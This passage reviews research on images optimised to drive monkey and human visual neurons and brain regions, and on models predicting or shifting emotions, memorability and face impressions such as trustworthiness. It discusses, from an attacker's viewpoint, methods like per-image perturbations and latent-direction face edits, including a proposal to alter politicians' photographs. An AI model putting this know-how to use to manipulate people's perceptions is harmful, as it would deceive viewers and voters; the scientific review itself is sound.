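The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the recordings. Every step from the pixels to the predicted response has a gradient, so the standard attacks on classifiers also work here, with the predicted firing rate in place of the probability of a label.

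Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, ran each of their experiments over two days:

1. On the first day, show a monkey 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, and record from electrodes in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex.
2. Overnight, fit the encoding model to about ten recording sites that respond reliably. (A site is the tip of one electrode, which generally picks up several neighbouring neurons.)
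3. Take photographs that the model has not seen, and compute a perturbation for each one that should change the sites' activity in a chosen way.
4. On the second day, show the clean and the altered photographs in random order, about 40 times each.
5. Compare the measured change in activity with the predicted one.

The method goes back to 2019, when Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo synthesised images for sites in V4, an intermediate visual area. According to MIT News, the images strongly activated neurons that the team had chosen in advance. The responses were stronger than those natural pictures produce. The team could control V4 sites as a group and, to some extent, independently of one another. The images did not have to resemble any photograph, so the result showed how strongly an image can drive a neuron, but not whether small perturbations could have a similar effect.

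The same year, Ponce and colleagues used no encoding model. They used a generative network to turn lists of numbers into pictures, showed the pictures to a monkey, and built the next generation of lists from those whose pictures made the neuron fire most. After many rounds, this produced an image that made the neuron fire strongly. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), have since used this method on neurons at three stages of the visual system, from the primary visual cortex to the posterior part of IT. In the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, Binxu Wang explains that when researchers choose the test pictures, they may miss the pattern a neuron responds to most because nobody thought of showing it. They could then mistakenly label a neuron a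 cat neuron because it responded to a picture of a cat.

Yuan and colleagues made an early attempt to combine neural control with a limited perturbation in *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020). They altered pictures of faces to shift both the responses of face-selective neurons in monkeys and the category that viewers reported. The perturbations had ℓ2 lengths of 21.4 to 43, and Guo and colleagues object that all are clearly visible. They add that above a length of about 20, anyone can fool people without a model of the brain by pasting in part of the target object.

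### How small a change a neuron responds to

Guo and colleagues wanted to know what happens at the much smaller budgets that researchers use against machines. They defined the sensitivity of a recording site as the largest change in its response $r$ that any perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over photographs and divided by σ, the site's ordinary variation from one clean photograph to the next:

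$$\tilde s(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \big| r(x) - r(x+\delta) \big| \Big]$$

A white-box attack estimates the maximum directly for a network, but the team had to approach it gradually for a neuron. They began with a robust classifier joined to the recording sites by random weights, computed perturbations for 1,000 photographs, showed them to a monkey, and refitted the model to the responses. They repeated this for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of perturbations with a length of 1 grew 2.7 times. A perturbation of that length is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, and when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, it changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level.

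The 21 sites in the monkey's IT cortex were about a tenth as sensitive as the units in the corresponding layer of a standard classifier, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust than machine vision. But the units of two robust classifiers were slightly less sensitive than the neurons, even though the comparison favoured the neurons. The team tested the networks with the strongest white-box attack it could devise, using 100 random starts, but tested the neurons only with perturbations from an imperfect model of them. Better attacks could only raise the neurons' measured sensitivity.

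The team also tried to reverse each neuron's apparent preferences. At one site, which responded least to dogs, a perturbation of length 2.5 was enough to make dog pictures as effective as pictures from the category it responded to most. Across 17 sites, the length needed averaged about 4, or 2.6 grey levels per value. At a length of 10, altered pictures from the least preferred categories drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for clean pictures from the most preferred ones. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category, so "face detector" is a poor description of a cell that can respond more strongly to a faintly altered picture of a dog than to any face.

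Fifty people recruited online then tried to detect the perturbations. They saw two pictures, one after the other, for a tenth of a second each, and said whether the two were identical. With perturbations of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since they noticed 97.4% of the pairs that showed two different photographs. So a change that people can hardly detect, even when they see the original a moment before or after, measurably alters firing in a monkey's brain. In the earlier experiments with robust classifiers, people did not start to report a chosen animal until the perturbation was about nine times as long.

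Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and offer two possible explanations. Object recognition may be less robust than commonly assumed, and a long enough search on human viewers would reveal it. Or some later stage may combine signals from many neurons in a way that corrects the errors of individual ones. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because recordings from 21 sites in one monkey provide little information about how the rest of the brain uses those signals. A robust classifier whose units are as steady as neurons can still misclassify images that people classify correctly.

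### Driving some neurons and sparing their neighbours

Making one neuron fire more is a crude kind of control if hundreds of others change too. The 2025 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues were about precision. If $\Delta(\delta)$ is the change that perturbation δ causes across $n$ sites, and $\hat u$ is a list of how much each site should change relative to the others, the task was in effect

$$\max_\delta \; \hat u \cdot \Delta(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \Delta_\perp(\delta) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}} \le b$$

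The first expression is the intended change, and $\Delta_\perp$ is the remaining change, or side effects. The team allowed a side effect $b$, as predicted by the model, of 0.1σ to 0.5σ. Here σ is a site's ordinary variation across photographs, so the site's whole natural range is about 4σ.

In the simplest test, the team recorded from seven sites and tried to raise one at a time, using 50 photographs:

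| Target | Range for clean photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered photographs | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

On average, the altered pictures produced stronger responses at the first two sites than any of the clean pictures had. Responses at the third site stayed within their natural range, though near the top. Responses at the other six sites mostly changed very little.

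The harder test was to change activity at several recording sites together, in an arbitrary proportion. Across four such experiments in three monkeys, the intended change averaged 2.7σ. It was 2.6 times as large as the side effects for a single picture, and 4.9 times as large after averaging over pictures, because the side effects differed in direction and partly cancelled. These averages slightly overstate how well the method works, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten target directions were the ones the model had rated easiest out of 637. Lowering activity worked less well than raising it, and the team mostly did not pursue it.

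As a demonstration, the team reproduced the logo of their university, MIT, in a monkey's brain activity. They split the logo into 11 columns, treated each column as a pattern of activity across six sites, and computed perturbations to casual smartphone photographs to produce those patterns. They imitated a wandering eye by showing each scene as eight successive crops, for about 180 milliseconds each. The logo is recognisable in a plot of the measured changes. The average shift was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ under ordinary laboratory conditions. The monkey stared at a fixed dot throughout, and the computer had every crop in advance.

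Two of the negative results matter more to an attacker than the logo does. Gaziv and colleagues used their model to look for one fixed pattern that would have the desired effect when added to any picture, and the predicted effect was about zero. Each photograph needs its own perturbation, so a tinted lens or a faint overlay on a screen would not work. The model also predicted shifts of 2.5σ to 8σ for most targets, well above what the electrodes recorded. When the team replaced the monkey with a simulated one built from the same network, precision still fell to a fifth of the predicted value, even with as many pictures for fitting as ImageNet contains. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from fitting the model to the sites, and a better theory of the visual system would not remove that part.

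The altered pictures look almost unchanged, but the team judged this by eye. They did not test what monkeys or people thought the pictures showed.

### Models that predict well and control badly

Designing these images depends on choosing the right network as the base of the encoding model. Comparing how well networks predict the responses of visual neurons to ordinary photographs is the usual way to choose, but it is nearly useless because hundreds of networks do about equally well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They altered each of ten photographs in 11 graded steps, so that the model predicted responses ranging from suppressed firing to strongly raised firing. If the model correctly captures what the neuron responds to, the neuron's actual firing should rise across the steps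 as predicted.

The team compared a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50, which predicted responses to new photographs similarly well. They then showed the graded images to two macaques and recorded from the five most reliable sites in each, in parts of IT that respond to faces. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured firing was 0.855 for images from the robust network and 0.470 for those from the standard one. In the second, it was 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard network's changed hair and fur.

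The project has since grown to include recordings from five macaques, in V3 and V4 as well as IT, and encoding models based on ten networks, according to a conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025). All but the oldest network, AlexNet, predicted the neurons' activity about equally well. The adversarially trained networks consistently gave the best control, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The team's October 2026 account, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, describes the 11 target firing rates as running from within the natural range to far beyond it.

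Why would a model that predicts so well fail to control? Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace it to how unevenly photographs vary. A toy case shows the idea. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a feature $x_1$, which varies a good deal between photographs (variance 1). A second feature $x_2$, some fine texture, hardly varies at all (variance 0.0001). Now suppose that the fitted model wrongly gives the texture three times the weight of the real feature:

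$$r = x_1 \qquad\qquad \hat r = x_1 + 3x_2$$

The mistake is invisible on ordinary photographs because the texture barely changes from one to the next. The correlation between prediction and response is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.0001}$, or more than 0.999. But an optimiser changes the image in the direction of the model's weights, which is mostly texture. The cosine of the angle between the model's direction and the neuron's is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9}$, or about 0.32, so the neuron's response changes less than a third as much as it would if an equally large change were made in the neuron's own direction. Nine tenths of the squared change goes into a texture the neuron ignores.

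The theory also explains why some networks whose own images failed to drive the neurons could still predict which of the other networks' images would succeed. The other networks' images stayed closer to the ways real photographs vary, where the bad weights don't impair predictions.

Robust training showed a similar advantage in a study of human hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard and a robust version of a network trained to recognise spoken words. They fitted both to brain scans of 30 people listening to everyday sounds, and the two predicted the scans equally well. They then synthesised sounds that made the two models' predictions as unrelated as possible across the whole auditory cortex. Some resembled speech, while others were warbling tones or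 dense clouds of noise. When six new people heard these sounds in a scanner, the standard model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero, while the robust model did slightly better than it had on everyday sounds. The sounds were designed to compare the models, not to produce a chosen brain response, and the study tested only one pair of networks. Still, it extends the advantage of robust training from a few dozen sites in monkeys to most of a human sensory system.

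A robust network is therefore the better starting point for designing images to control brain activity, as the experiments on people's category reports also suggest. Reznik and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success, because an image can drive neurons in the intended direction even when the model and the brain correspond only in part. The category boundaries of the robust models they tested still differed from people's.

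### Regions of the human brain

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so most human work relies on functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The signal is slow, and each voxel, the smallest volume measured, is a couple of millimetres across and combines signals from a very large number of neurons. An image can raise activity in a region the size of a fingernail, but researchers cannot use fMRI to target one cell in that region and not its neighbour.

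In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used public data from eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. They fitted an encoding model to each person and averaged the eight models, then used this group model to look for images that should strongly activate one of three brain regions, which respond mainly to faces, to bodies and to written words. Some images were the best of 72,000 photographs, and the others came from an image generator guided by the model.

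Six new people then viewed 480 images in a scanner. In all three regions, images chosen for maximum activity produced more activity than images chosen for average activity. The difference was larger for people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. But this was an easy test to pass, because the best images for the face region were mostly faces, and neuroscientists have known since the 1990s that faces activate that region. Optimised synthetic images did no better there than well-chosen photographs, and they did worse in the word region, apparently because the generator drew speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible writing.

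The second session was more ambitious. The team used each person's first scan to adjust the model to that person, and generated images for that individual's face region, an area called FFA1. If personal tuning helps, these images should beat both the group's images and those made for the other five people. The table shows by how much they did so, on a normalised scale, from the earliest face region to the latest:

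| Face region | Gain over group images | Gain over other people's images |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| FFA1 (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| FFA2 | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal | 0.122 | 0.134* |

An asterisk marks gains that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Personalised images raised responses, but not in the region they were made for. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains process the basic layout of a face similarly and differ more in later processing, such as recognising whose face it is. That is plausible, but their test for a steady increase along the pathway was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). Selecting photographs for each person, rather than generating images, brought no benefit in any region. The study had only six people and a few dozen images per condition, so it could easily have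 missed a modest effect in FFA1.

Henderson and colleagues described a newer experiment with finer control at a conference in May 2026 (Vision Sciences Society, *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, 2026). Their tool, BrainDiVE, uses the gradient of an fMRI encoding model to guide a diffusion model as it generates an image. Twelve new participants viewed the images in a scanner, and the encoding model did not have to be fitted to each of them. The images activated the intended regions more selectively than natural images did, and the team could produce different responses in two neighbouring face regions, OFA and FFA. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

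Other projects have mostly tested their images on predicted brain activity. BrainACTIV, by Cerdas and colleagues (2025), uses a diffusion model to edit a photograph so that a chosen brain region should respond more or less to it, but the evidence that the edits work comes from an encoding model's predictions. That evidence is weak because, as in the toy example, a model can be right about photographs and wrong about the images an optimiser makes from them. In another talk in the same 2026 session, Ruolin Wang and colleagues tested 126 encoding models of the regions for faces, places and bodies against eight sets of fMRI data, and found that the models failed to predict responses to synthetic images.

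*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. EEG is much cheaper than fMRI and tracks brain activity from millisecond to millisecond, but it is noisy and shows only roughly where a signal comes from. The system shows a few images, scores how closely the EEG response matches a target response, and uses the scores to choose or generate the next images. A simple statistical model fitted to the scores supplies an approximate gradient, so the system doesn't need one from the brain.

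Most of the tests, however, used a network trained to imitate EEG instead of a real brain. Li and colleagues call real-time recording costly and impractical on a large scale. Averaged over the half second after a picture appears, the simulated EEG correlated with real EEG at about 0.33. Noise in the recordings limits how high this correlation could be, but the limit was at least 0.39. In one test the system searched 600 pictures for those whose simulated EEG was closest to that of a hidden target, and it improved steadily on random choice. This shows that the search works on a fixed function, whereas a person's responses can change with fatigue and attention. The team also ran two experiments on people. In one, real EEG guided the search for a picture that matched what the participant had in mind. The other targeted emotions and used the participants' own ratings instead of their EEG.

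An attacker who wanted a model of one particular person would once have needed many hours of that person's scans. The amount needed is falling, though the attacker would still need a scanner and a willing participant. Gu and colleagues personalised their models with about 2% as much data as the original eight people had supplied. Andrew Luo and colleagues, also in the 2026 session, described a model that predicts a new person's responses from a small set of examples, with no further training.

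### From a neuron's firing to what someone sees

Every picture changes the viewer's brain activity, and a photograph of a face raises activity in the face regions of almost anyone, so controlling neurons isn't exploitation in itself. The monkey experiments go further because the change to the picture can be tiny, the experimenters choose its effect in advance, and it can push a group of neurons into states that natural pictures rarely produce. The images therefore do well on the direction and size tests for an exploit. The rejection test doesn't apply, because a firing rate isn't a judgement that the viewer could take back.

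A large effect on a few neurons may also have next to no effect on a judgement. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons. Suppose that a decision about what a picture shows depends equally on just 1,000 of them, all varying independently. Pushing one neuron up by 2.7σ, the average shift that Gaziv and colleagues achieved, moves the total by

$$\frac{2.7}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.085$$

of its own ordinary variation. This may be most of the answer to Guo's paradox. A perturbation computed for one site wastes its budget as far as the decision is concerned, and averaging over many cells corrects errors without any special mechanism. The argument gives no protection against an attacker who aims at the decision itself and nudges all 1,000 neurons slightly in the direction that counts. The perturbations from robust classifiers, which change what people report, probably do something of this kind.

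Gaziv and colleagues offer another explanation for why nearly unchanged pictures can have strong neural effects. Many different states of IT may correspond to the same experience, just as many mixtures of light look yellow. An image could then move the brain from one of those states to another without the viewer noticing. They speculate that this unnoticed change might still affect areas that receive signals from IT, such as the prefrontal cortex or the amygdala. But they have recorded only from IT, and from about ten sites at a time.

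Electrode experiments provide good evidence that changing activity in the visual cortex can change behaviour. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome showed that weak currents in a monkey's visual cortex influence its judgements of which way something is moving. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a network model to decide where to stimulate the higher visual cortex of two macaques, and changed their choices in a recognition task. A current excites whole clusters of neighbouring cells whatever is on the screen, whereas a perturbed image has to act through the eye, along with everything else in the picture. The image experiments establish that changing pixels can change neural activity, and the electrode experiments establish that changing neural activity can change choices. Nobody seems to have tested both steps in one animal, by designing faint perturbations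 for recorded neurons and then measuring what the animal decides.

Brain activity that closely follows an image does not necessarily mean that the viewer is aware of the image. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports on a preprint in which awareness of an image did not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it. Increased activity in the face region during a brain scan is even weaker evidence of what the viewer experiences. The person may have seen a more vivid face, paid more attention, or noticed no difference they could describe. Gu and colleagues asked their participants only to press a button when a picture repeated.

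### Treatments that researchers propose

Most of these teams are interested in medical uses. Doctors can already alter brain activity with implanted electrodes or magnetic pulses through the skull, but electrodes require surgery, and Gu and colleagues point out that both methods have limited specificity. They hope that images tuned to a patient could activate or suppress chosen brain networks without electrodes or magnetic pulses. Li and colleagues mention cognitive enhancement and rehabilitation after brain injury. Gaziv and colleagues imagine augmented-reality glasses that slightly alter whatever the wearer sees throughout the day without disturbing ordinary vision.

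None of the experiments on recorded neurons or fMRI regions treated a patient, and the glasses are a long way off. Finding a perturbation for one picture in Gaziv's monkey experiments usually took 5,000 optimisation steps. People move their eyes several times a second, and each movement brings a new image that needs a new perturbation. The glasses would have about a fifth of a second to work out where the eye has landed, compute the perturbation and display it. A network trained to produce perturbations in a single pass might be fast enough. The encoding model would be harder to obtain. In the monkeys, it was built from some 20,000 picture presentations and required electrodes in the cortex, which involve the surgery that the glasses are supposed to replace. An fMRI model would avoid the surgery but could target only whole regions.

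It is also unclear how long any benefit would last. Gaziv and colleagues counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, and mixed the pictures so that the neurons would not adapt to them. A patient wearing the glasses would see the same kind of perturbation for hours. Neurons tend to respond less to a repeated stimulus, and the motion aftereffect shows that this adaptation can also bias the viewer's perception in the opposite direction.

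## Whether optimised images can control feelings and impressions

A picture can frighten or charm someone who sees exactly what it shows, so an attacker who wants to influence feelings doesn't need to make viewers misidentify what is in it. Psychologists usually describe such reactions by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and their arousal, which is how calm or intense it is. Pictures of a wound and of a passionate kiss may both score high on arousal but have opposite valence.

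Three claims about emotional images are easy to run together:

1. A model can predict how ordinary pictures make people feel.
2. A model can guide the making of new pictures that it predicts will be highly emotional.
3. Those new pictures move people more than ordinary emotional pictures do.

Write $h(x)$ for people's average reaction to picture $x$, and $m(x)$ for the model's prediction of it. An optimiser searches for the picture $x^*$ with the highest prediction, so a high $m(x^*)$ is almost guaranteed and reveals little about people. To show that optimisation gives anyone new power over feelings, an experiment would have to find that

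$$h(x^*) > \max_{x \,\in\, \text{photographs}} h(x)$$

Good predictions don't settle this. Some encoding models of monkey neurons predicted responses to photographs well but controlled the neurons badly.

### Predicting how a picture makes people feel

Kragel, Reddan and colleagues built EmoNet, the best-known model of this kind, in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system* (2019). They retrained AlexNet, which had learned to recognise objects, to sort pictures by the emotion they evoke, and tested it on more than 25,000 images and films. According to CU Boulder's *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019), EmoNet reliably identified 11 of 20 emotion categories. It was over 95% accurate on pictures that evoke craving or sexual desire, but performed poorly on confusion, awe and surprise. It also sorted short film clips into romantic comedies, action films and horror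 films, three quarters of them correctly.

EmoNet's output for very simple images shows that predicting feelings is very different from controlling them. EmoNet classified a black screen as "anxiety" and a plain red one as "craving". These associations may well help it classify real photographs, since frightening scenes are often dark, but a black screen is unlikely to make people anxious. An optimiser that relied on EmoNet could easily exploit such shortcuts.

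The team also scanned 18 people while they looked at 112 pictures, and found that activity in the visual cortex matched the activity of EmoNet's emotion units. Kragel concluded that the visual cortex itself helps to process emotion. The information may instead come back to the visual cortex from the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain important for emotion and motivation.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a network trained only to recognise objects also carries information about emotion. Some of its units responded most to pleasant pictures, some to neutral ones and some to unpleasant ones, and these preferences held across two collections of photographs. The team then trained a new final layer to recognise unpleasant pictures. In one collection, silencing the units that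 preferred unpleasant pictures cut the network's score on this task from 0.62 to as little as 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. So a system with no amygdala can pick up a good deal about emotion just by learning to recognise objects, though this doesn't rule out a contribution from the amygdala in people.

A survey of 180 vision networks supports the same conclusion. In *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect*, Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used networks that had learned only standard vision tasks. For each network, they fitted a linear model to predict people's ratings of arousal, valence and beauty from the network's internal features. The main set contained 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, with arousal and valence ratings from 822 people and beauty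 ratings from another 751.

On average, the networks explained 53% of the explainable variance, which is the part of the variation in average ratings that would reappear with a new group of raters. The best network explained 72%. Explaining 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 with the group's average rating. For arousal and beauty, the typical network agreed with that average about as well as the third of raters whose ratings were closest to it.

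Networks with random weights predicted ratings far worse than trained networks, whose deepest layers predicted them best. Deep layers mostly represent what a picture shows rather than its colours and edges. The networks may therefore predict feelings largely by recognising content that people react to, such as a puppy or an injury. Such predictions would help someone choose which photograph to publish, but they are poor evidence that anyone could change the feeling a picture produces without changing what it shows.

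*Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest model in this group, which predicts brain responses instead of ratings. It is based on EEG recordings from 88 people who looked at 360 photographs. CLIP, the network that matches photographs with captions, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to predict each person's EEG wave. For most photographs kept out of training, the correlation between simulated and real recordings was above 0.6.

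Much of that agreement comes from the general shape of the wave, which is similar for any picture. A harder test concerns the late positive potential, a part of the wave between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a picture appears that is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. Santos-Mayo and colleagues simulated it for 1,078 standard emotional photographs. The simulated size correlated with people's arousal ratings at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Real recordings don't follow arousal ratings very closely either, so the weak correlation isn't entirely due to flaws in the model.

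Concept2Brain would have two further weaknesses as a guide for designing images. Pleasant and unpleasant pictures both enlarge the late positive potential, so an image optimised to enlarge it might delight or disgust people. The model also failed badly on one erotic photograph, where the correlation between simulated and real EEG was −0.2. The team suspects that safety restrictions kept CLIP from representing the picture properly. An attacker would need the model to be accurate on highly emotional pictures like this one.

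### Images that excite a model of the amygdala

In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Jang and Kragel generated images, starting with brain scans of 20 people watching the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. They passed every fifth frame of the film through EmoNet and fitted an encoding model for each viewer to predict amygdala activity from 4,096 of EmoNet's internal numbers.

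The predictions were only slightly better than chance. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.046 in the amygdala, compared with 0.073 in the inferotemporal cortex and 0.217 in the early visual cortex. A correlation of 0.046 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation. Some of the remainder is noise in the scans that no model could predict, and some is the amygdala's response to dialogue and music, which a model of the pictures can't capture.

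To see what the models had learned, Jang and Kragel ran them on photographs with known emotional ratings. Predicted amygdala activity rose slightly with pleasantness overall, but among unpleasant photographs it was higher for the more unpleasant ones. It rose about as consistently with the amount of fine detail as with pleasantness, and showed no overall relation to arousal. An image that maximises predicted activity could therefore be very pleasant, very unpleasant or just finely detailed.

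They then used an image generator and an evolutionary search to make pictures that the models predicted would strongly activate the whole amygdala, one of its four subregions, or one of two visual areas. For three of the four subregions, the images made to activate it raised its predicted activity more than other images did. The images also differed visibly by target. A classifier identified an image's target subregion 70% of the time, but when the targets were random groups of amygdala voxels, it was right 27% of the time, close to guessing.

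All of these tests used only the models. Jang and Kragel made 686 images and do not report showing any of them to a person. They wanted to know whether the models of the subregions differ systematically, and their results are evidence that they do. The results are not evidence that the images would affect anyone's feelings. Jang's later dissertation, *An Exploration of Amygdala Function Using Sensory-Driven Optimized Images* (2026), may contain a test on people, but it is under embargo until May 2028.

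*The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes images that researchers generated with a "Visual Valence Model", and reports that human observers could also recognise them as pleasant or unpleasant. This is better evidence than a model's own prediction, but people can recognise an image as pleasant without being pleased by it. The same project found that natural scenes and living things produced the most positive responses and man-made objects more negative ones, so a generator could produce images that people recognise as pleasant by drawing something like a meadow.

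### How generated pictures compare with photographs

Among optimised images, the swirling patterns known as deep dreams have been studied most for their effect on reported feelings. For *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli "deep-dreamed" by artificial neural networks* (2024), Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues made 720 of these images, five for each of 144 layers and sub-layers of an image classifier. They started each image from faint noise on a grey background and changed it to activate its layer as strongly as possible. Each of 150 people then rated 48 images on two sliders, from "unhappy" to "happy" and from "calm" to "excited".

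Images for some layers got ratings significantly above or below the neutral midpoint. But with 144 layers and two scales, about 14 results would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A layer's depth in the network made no clear difference to people's reactions. The team found differences between some types of layer, but presents these as examples from many possible groupings.

Six simple image properties, including hue, brightness and two measures of visual clutter, together explained 37% of the differences between layers in arousal, or how exciting people found the abstract patterns. A designer could change most of these properties without a neural network. The same properties did not significantly predict valence, or how much people liked the patterns. The team gives a figure of 3.3% for valence, which seems to include a correction that the arousal figure lacks, but even without it the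 test statistic implies only about 7%.

People's mood that day and their self-esteem made no significant difference to their average ratings, but people often disagreed about the same kind of image. For one layer, one group of viewers found the images calm and pleasant, while the other found them exciting and unpleasant. Averaging the ratings would put these images near the neutral midpoint, though hardly anyone felt neutral about them.

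The study can't show that optimisation produces stronger feelings, because Marczak-Czajka and colleagues optimised the images to excite network layers rather than to affect people, and didn't compare them with ordinary photographs.

In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated pictures directly with photographs. They took pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs, mostly from the collection that emotion researchers use most, and made an AI-generated counterpart of each. To make each counterpart, they had a model describe the photograph, then gave an image generator a prompt based on that description. Across two experiments, 109 people viewed both kinds of picture without being told that some were AI-generated.

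The team collected ratings and also measured pupil size, the late positive potential and alpha power. Alpha power is the strength of a brain rhythm of about 10 cycles a second, which weakens more when people look at emotional pictures than at neutral ones. The table shows how strongly each measure followed the expected pattern, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). The expected pattern is a steady change from pleasant to unpleasant pictures for valence, and a difference between emotional and neutral pictures for the other measures.

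| Measure | Photographs, experiment 1 | Generated, experiment 1 | Photographs, experiment 2 | Generated, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence ratings | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Arousal ratings | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Late positive potential | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Alpha power | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Ratings were almost equally strong for generated pictures and photographs, but bodily and brain responses were mostly weaker for the generated ones. The gap in the late positive potential arose partly because the generated neutral pictures were more engaging than the neutral photographs, which reduced their contrast with the emotional pictures. In the first experiment, the black background made people's pupils shrink sharply whenever a picture appeared, which may explain the missing pupil effect.

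Any claim that images can control feelings has to distinguish ratings from physical responses. Someone can rate a picture of an injury as very unpleasant because it obviously shows something unpleasant, so the rating alone doesn't show how much they felt. In *Beyond traditional stimuli*, two groups of people rated AI-generated negative images as clearly more unpleasant and more arousing than neutral ones, but these ratings have the same limitation.

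Gilbert and colleagues' result shows that producing an emotional picture by computer gives no automatic advantage over photographs. It doesn't show that optimised images would be weaker, because the researchers didn't use people's reactions to improve the pictures. Nobody seems to have optimised images for their emotional effect and then tested them against the most powerful photographs available, so there is no direct evidence yet that such images would move people more than ordinary ones.

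### Faces and memory

Researchers have had more success with impressions of faces. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments*, collected over a million judgements of generated faces on more than 30 attributes, including trustworthiness. An image generator can draw a face from a list of numbers $z$, so the team could fit a simple model from those numbers to people's ratings and then use it to change a face:

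$$\hat r(z) = w \cdot z + b \qquad\qquad z' = z + \alpha w$$

The weights $w$ give the direction in which to change the numbers to make a face look more trustworthy, and α sets how far to move in that direction. A negative α makes the face look less trustworthy. To alter a real photograph, one first finds the numbers that make the generator reproduce it. The model predicted average judgements almost as well as the agreement between human raters allowed.

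People's ratings confirm that this general approach works. In *Validation of Data-Driven Computational Models of Social Perception of Faces*, Todorov, Dotsch and colleagues (2013) tested earlier models that adjusted computer-drawn faces. Ratings followed the models' predictions for all seven impressions tested, including trustworthiness, competence and threat. These impressions overlap, so it is hard to change one without changing the others. For example, a face that looks more trustworthy also tends to look a little happier.

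Memorability is a useful case because researchers can measure it without asking for anyone's opinion. In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) used a model that predicts how well people will remember a picture to find a direction in an image generator's numbers, much like $w$ above. They showed people a stream of generated pictures and asked them to press a key whenever a picture repeated. People recognised pictures moved towards "memorable" more often, and pictures moved the other way less often. The changes were easy to see and often made the main object larger.

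Both methods meet the test of direction, since the designer decides in advance whether to make a face look more or less trustworthy, or a picture easier or harder to remember. They fail the test of size because neither keeps its changes within a small perturbation budget. The altered face in effect shows a slightly different person, or the same person with another expression.

### The politician's photograph

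Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might train several networks on people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then compute perturbations that make a politician look more or less trustworthy in a photograph. News reports or political advertisements could then carry the altered photographs.

Researchers have since shown that models can predict such ratings, and that visible changes to unfamiliar faces can shift them in a chosen direction. No published experiment seems to have tested the rest of the suggestion, that a faint perturbation could make a face look less trustworthy to people with time to look at it. The nearest evidence is the 2 to 3% bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured when they asked people which of two copies of an image looked more like a cat. Newspaper readers, by contrast, see one photograph and make no such comparison.

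Politicians are also rarely strangers to voters, who may already know their party, record and voice, so one more photograph may have less effect. First impressions could still matter for candidates whom voters hardly know. Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, asked people who didn't recognise the candidates which of two looked more competent. The candidate they chose won in about 70% of US Senate races. This is only a correlation, and stronger candidates may have better photographs, or parties may put forward competent-looking people where they expect to win.

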